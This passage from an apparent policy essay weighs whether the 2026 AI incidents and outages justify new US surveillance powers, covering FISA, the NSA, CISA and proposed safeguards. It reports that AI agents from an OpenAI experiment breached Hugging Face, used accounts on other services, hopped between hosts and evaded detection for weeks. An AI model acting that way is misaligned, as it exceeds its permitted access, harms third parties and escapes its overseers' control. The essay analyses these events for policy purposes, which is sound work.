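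The lack of chatter was weak evidence against a foreign attack, because a competent foreign service would be unlikely to reveal its involvement. The recovery was better evidence, though disconnecting a hacked machine could also have restored service. Engineers then ran tests at a Florida laboratory belonging to L3Harris, the company that runs the network, and checked sites in Arkansas and Texas, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. On 30 November L3Harris blamed two incompatible types of router and said a change from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). L3Harris had an interest in that explanation, since Duffy had asked whether its installers were at fault, but it still fits the other evidence much better than a foreign attack does.

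FBI cyber teams examined the wider run of outages from the start and found no malicious activity, as Fox 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages* reported. CISA used an even simpler check, comparing the number of outages with the previous 52 weeks. Rob Karas, a CISA manager, said outages were up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). None of the checks that officials described publicly required reading strangers' messages.

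AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the failures. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the NSA's outage followed repairs to a software flaw that researchers had found with AI. He said some systems did not restart as expected after the repairs. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance.

Many people doubted the official explanation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that if it was all a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". Even so, the best-documented requests were modest:

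- Duffy wanted more money to modernise air traffic control.
- Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin planned a call with industry and suggested that companies warn customers before large software repairs.
- Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the assumption that the outages were ordinary, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).
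- Representative Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, called for investigations and blamed cuts at CISA, as Common Dreams' *'We Demand Transparency and Investigations,' Says Ramirez* (2026) reported.

None of these would have let an agency monitor more domestic traffic. Supporters of Section 702 were trying to restore it, but they had been doing so since it lapsed in June. The absence of a new public request is mildly reassuring, though officials had ruled out an attack within a day and had no enemy to pursue. It is also limited evidence about what officials might do in secret, since George W. Bush did not announce Stellar Wind when he ordered it.

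### Speed

AI agents can work much faster than the legal system. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions over about four and a half days, an average of roughly 160 an hour. An AI agent working at that speed on a server in Virginia could move off it before an FBI lawyer had finished describing the server to a judge. Paul Nakasone had already complained that foreign hackers could outpace the legal system, and AI strengthens that complaint.

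The law did not cause the delay in July, because OpenAI needed nobody's permission to look at its own systems and still missed or misunderstood the signs for weeks. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though that estimate benefits from hindsight. Such monitoring raises few of the civil liberties problems of government surveillance, since the company is watching its own experiments.

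The techniques for stopping a fast attacker are also fairly ordinary. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argued that the attacker used familiar methods, though its speed and autonomy were new. Companies still need to isolate risky software and limit what each password can open, and a faster wiretap would do neither.

Existing exceptions cover most of the first day, because monitoring with a victim's consent, recording metadata during an attack and FISA surveillance of a foreign power can all begin without a judge's prior approval. When a judge does approve surveillance of a machine or an account, the approval lasts for days or weeks, so 160 actions an hour would not each need a separate decision.

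An agent that keeps changing hosts is the harder problem. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the July incident. A federal metadata order already applies to any provider in the country whose help the FBI needs, but content orders are more specific, and each unwilling company could require more paperwork. The government could reduce delays by keeping judges and prosecutors on call and drafting applications in advance. If that proved too slow, Congress could allow a single content order to cover a specified agent as it moves between providers, provided the judge is promptly told of each move.

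### Doubt over who is responsible

Surveillance law often depends on who the target is, which may be the last thing investigators learn in an AI emergency. OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents to an intrusion that had begun on 9 July. In September, Transluce was still finding activity that it could not clearly attribute. An official could reasonably argue that the NSA should be allowed to monitor first and determine the target's legal category later, because it might never find proof of a foreign connection if it had to wait for that proof before looking.

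The events of 2026 are a good argument against letting the NSA monitor domestic systems on suspicion of foreign involvement alone. The attacker in July was an American company's experiment, and the apparent attack in November was a network fault. Under such a rule, the NSA could have started monitoring both times on a mistaken suspicion. The two incidents show that an alarming event can look foreign when it isn't. They are too few to show how often that happens, and foreign states do attack American networks.

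The people who solved each puzzle already had lawful access to the evidence. OpenAI had its own records, and the FAA and L3Harris had their own equipment. The FBI can use most of its criminal investigative powers without a named suspect, and with the Attorney General's approval, the NSA can search data it already holds for a foreign connection.

The one real gap is that the emergency rule for criminal wiretaps might not cover an AI agent that is destroying companies' records under nobody's direction and without endangering anyone. Congress could extend the rule to ongoing attacks on computers, which the emergency rule for metadata already covers. More wiretaps would then start without a judge's approval, but investigators would still have to apply for an order within 48 hours, and the NSA would gain no new power.

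### A threat hosted at home

The NSA watches foreign networks, so it may see little of an agent that starts on one American server and attacks another. The July incident began in the research systems of a San Francisco company. Supporters of a larger NSA role could argue that the old division between foreign and domestic threats makes no sense when an attack doesn't have to cross a border.

A domestic server is also the easiest kind for a court to reach. The FBI has much less control over a server in a hostile country. The SolarWinds case showed that the government can miss an intruder even on a network it has full legal authority to monitor.

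In 2026 the government lacked information that companies already had or could have found. The Department of Education could check its own website without any surveillance power, and its reviews found no damage. Many other organisations may not have known there was anything to check until OpenAI wrote to them.

Officials can't ask for a warrant for an incident they have never heard of, and no exception to the surveillance laws fixes that. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events. He wanted to expand those laws because OpenAI's planned system for reporting incidents was voluntary. A reporting duty might lead companies to send regulators too many trivial reports, or to examine their models less closely to avoid finding anything. Still, it would give the government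 a specific place to look, which is much less intrusive than monitoring every data centre.

Once investigators know where the agent is, existing law gives them most of what they need. It works less well against a dishonest hosting company, because investigators need evidence from elsewhere before a judge will let them search its machines. The agent's victims could often provide that evidence.

### Dependence on the NSA's experts

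In a crisis, it would be tempting to give the whole response to the NSA, because it has specialists few civilian agencies could match. President Trump's June executive order also gave it a leading role in testing AI models. CISA, meanwhile, lost staff last year and has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office, according to WFTV's *Takeaways from Mullin's House testimony on cyber outages*. The technical problem is getting harder too. Karas told a conference in November that an AI system had taken control of a web application in a test, and that three specialists with 60 years of combined experience could not work out how, according to MeriTalk.

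However, the government can use the NSA's experts without giving the agency new collection powers. Executive Order 12333 lets them help the FBI with material the FBI has lawfully obtained. Private specialists can help too. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike in July, and Hugging Face hired outside forensic investigators.

The NSA's own systems can also fail. When its internal network went down on 17 November, the agency closed its headquarters to most staff that night, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued*. The agency said its most important functions kept working. Even so, it would be unwise to let the response depend on one organisation.

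The law therefore already meets this need, provided that the FBI and CISA have enough staff to use the NSA's help. If they don't, NSA staff sent as advisers could end up running the investigation. Hiring more civilian specialists would cost money, but it would avoid a legal change that would outlast the staffing shortage.

### When AI can read everything

Until recently, agencies could not have read all the traffic in American data centres even if the law had allowed it. AI makes this more realistic. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours, work that would normally have taken days. A government could cite that success to argue for running the same kind of analysis on the whole country's networks. It might also argue that a system that reads a message and immediately deletes it does hardly any harm to privacy.

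The comparison with Hugging Face is weak. The company was searching records of an attack on its own systems. It kept the data there and ran an open-weight model on its own machines, after commercial models' safety rules blocked requests containing real attack commands. A filter on a national network would examine the messages of people who had no connection to the attack. Someone would also have to decide what the filter looked for, and officials could change that later.

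Scanning everyone would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a filter examines a million rented servers, ten of which are running the agent. If it wrongly flags one innocent server in a thousand, it will flag about 1,000 innocent customers. Even if it also finds all ten copies, 99% of its alerts will be wrong. Such an alert would justify asking the hosting company to take another look, but it would hardly amount to probable cause for a search.

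AI could also make searches narrower. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave his own AI agent examples of posts by suspected OpenAI agents and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. A volunteer group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. The group hasn't proved who ran all those agents, but it needed no intelligence powers to look for them on the public web.

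Existing law lets a company use AI to protect its own network and lets the FBI use AI on evidence it has lawfully collected. No exception clearly allows the government to scan all domestic traffic, though officials might want to. The false alarms from such scanning are one good reason to keep this limit. The rules on searching data that agencies already hold still need strengthening to cover searches by AI models.

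### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Clayton that coordinates federal AI policy. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon technology official and the head of the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its name follows a 29 September executive order that told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI in many official documents.

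The task force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do, so its report should be due around the start of February 2027. It will also review how companies report AI break-ins and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing authorities, according to STL.News (2026). The task force has no new power to investigate companies or monitor networks.

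Clayton's role is defensible because the Director of National Intelligence already coordinates the agencies that would know whether a foreign state was behind an attack, and someone has to stop the FBI, CISA and the Pentagon from working separately. Including the Federal Trade Commission adds an agency that protects consumers. The limit to existing authorities is also reassuring.

The case against it is that the head of the intelligence agencies would shape policy on American companies and their customers. If the task force recommended sending incident reports through his office, information from domestic networks could routinely reach the intelligence agencies without a change to FISA. Clayton would also judge whether an event was an attack while helping decide what powers the government needed to deal with attacks. There is no evidence that this dual role affected his assessment in November,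 when he played down the threat, but a future director might be less restrained.

A civilian agency could receive the reports instead and pass on those with a foreign connection, which would preserve most of the benefit of Clayton's coordination. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, the administration prefers cooperation with AI companies to regulation. The reporting system may therefore stay voluntary, and companies might then share a lot about outsiders who threaten them but less about their own failed experiments.

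### The campaign to make AI critical infrastructure

AI industry groups have spent months asking the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a category that includes dams, nuclear plants and hospitals. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reported that the designation would help AI companies and law enforcement agencies exchange information about US citizens. His sources said its main effect would be to increase surveillance of people who criticise AI.

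Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group, argued in an August report that AI should have its own category because so many critical industries now depend on it. If one AI service supports hospitals and power companies, its failure could affect them all at once. A recognised channel to the government could help a company warn those customers quickly, or learn from the FBI that a foreign intelligence service was trying to steal its models. Companies also need to be able to report real threats against their staff and buildings.

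The fear of spying on critics has some historical basis, since the FBI and the Army gathered files on peaceful protesters in the 1960s. But Boguslaw relied on unnamed sources for his claim about the campaign's main purpose. A designation also would not by itself let anyone tap a telephone or read a customer's messages, because FISA and the wiretap laws would still apply.

Explicitly designating AI as critical infrastructure would make it easier to invoke NSA search powers and the Defense Production Act after an attack on an AI company, although many data centres probably fall under existing categories. Protecting critical infrastructure is one of the grounds on which the NSA may search data it already holds for information about Americans, and it counts as national defence under the Act.

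The surveillance laws also do little to stop a company from telling the FBI who attended a protest outside its offices, because that information does not come from a customer's communications. The government could limit the new reporting channel to technical details and specific threats of violence or sabotage, and forbid reports based only on a person's opinions or attendance at a lawful protest. Supporters who mainly want protection from hackers would lose very little under these limits.

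### Safeguards to settle in advance

Congress will have a chance to discuss such rules on 10 December, when the House Homeland Security Committee is scheduled to hold *Not If, But When*, a hearing on the country's readiness for a major AI incident. Several safeguards would be much easier to agree on now than during an attack, and most would add little delay on the first day.

Congress could require a civilian agency to lead any emergency domestic monitoring. This is close to the present arrangement, in which the FBI investigates and CISA helps companies defend themselves, but a written rule would make it harder for a president to put the NSA in charge. Nakasone said in 2021 that he did not want new domestic powers for the NSA. A civilian lead would need enough staff, and Ramirez has complained about cuts at CISA. The NSA might lose some hours passing information through another agency, though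 joint teams and legal approvals prepared beforehand could reduce the delay.

Companies could also search for the agent themselves. The government would give them a description of it, such as pieces of its code and the addresses it used. Each company would search its own machines and report only the matches, and the FBI would then get a warrant or the customer's consent to look further. If the government made the search compulsory, a judge should approve the description first. The description would have to be specific, because a search for a popular AI model would flag thousands of people using it innocently.

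Company-run searches are not drawn from a detailed plan before Congress. They extend what happened in 2026, when OpenAI searched its own logs and Wiedermann-Möller's volunteers searched public websites. They would probably be slower than a central government scan. Some companies would lack the staff, and one that was working with the operator could lie. The description of the agent might also leak and help its owner disguise it. These are real drawbacks, but the government could focus its own investigators on the companies that refused or gave suspicious answers.

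Any new emergency power should also expire quickly, and the Cato Institute wants governments to set that limit in advance. Seven days would match FISA's emergency rule. Stellar Wind showed that an expiry date achieves little when the President can renew his own programme, so a judge would have to approve any extension, and Congress would also have to approve a long one. These limits would not delay the response on the first day, but lawyers would have to prepare the renewal while the response was still under way.

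Congress could extend FISA's rule on destroying domestic communications to everything an emergency search gathers about uninvolved people, but investigators sometimes learn what matters only months later. In September, OpenAI was still working out what its agents had done earlier in the year, and rapid deletion might have destroyed useful evidence. Agencies could keep the agent's code and the addresses of infected machines, delete unrelated messages within days, and leave disputed material under a court's control. Sorting the data would take staff time but would not delay the initial search.

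The last safeguard is to publish what happened. Critics of the June executive order have objected that it requires no unclassified report to Congress, and Casar has demanded similar openness from OpenAI. Publication need not slow an emergency response, because it can wait until the danger has passed. OpenAI released a detailed account of the Hugging Face incident 38 days after its security alert, so the government could reasonably publish an outline within 90 days, leaving out names and technical details that would help an attacker. The overdue FISA Court ruling shows that officials can miss a deadline without much consequence, so Congress could make the emergency power end automatically if the account is late.
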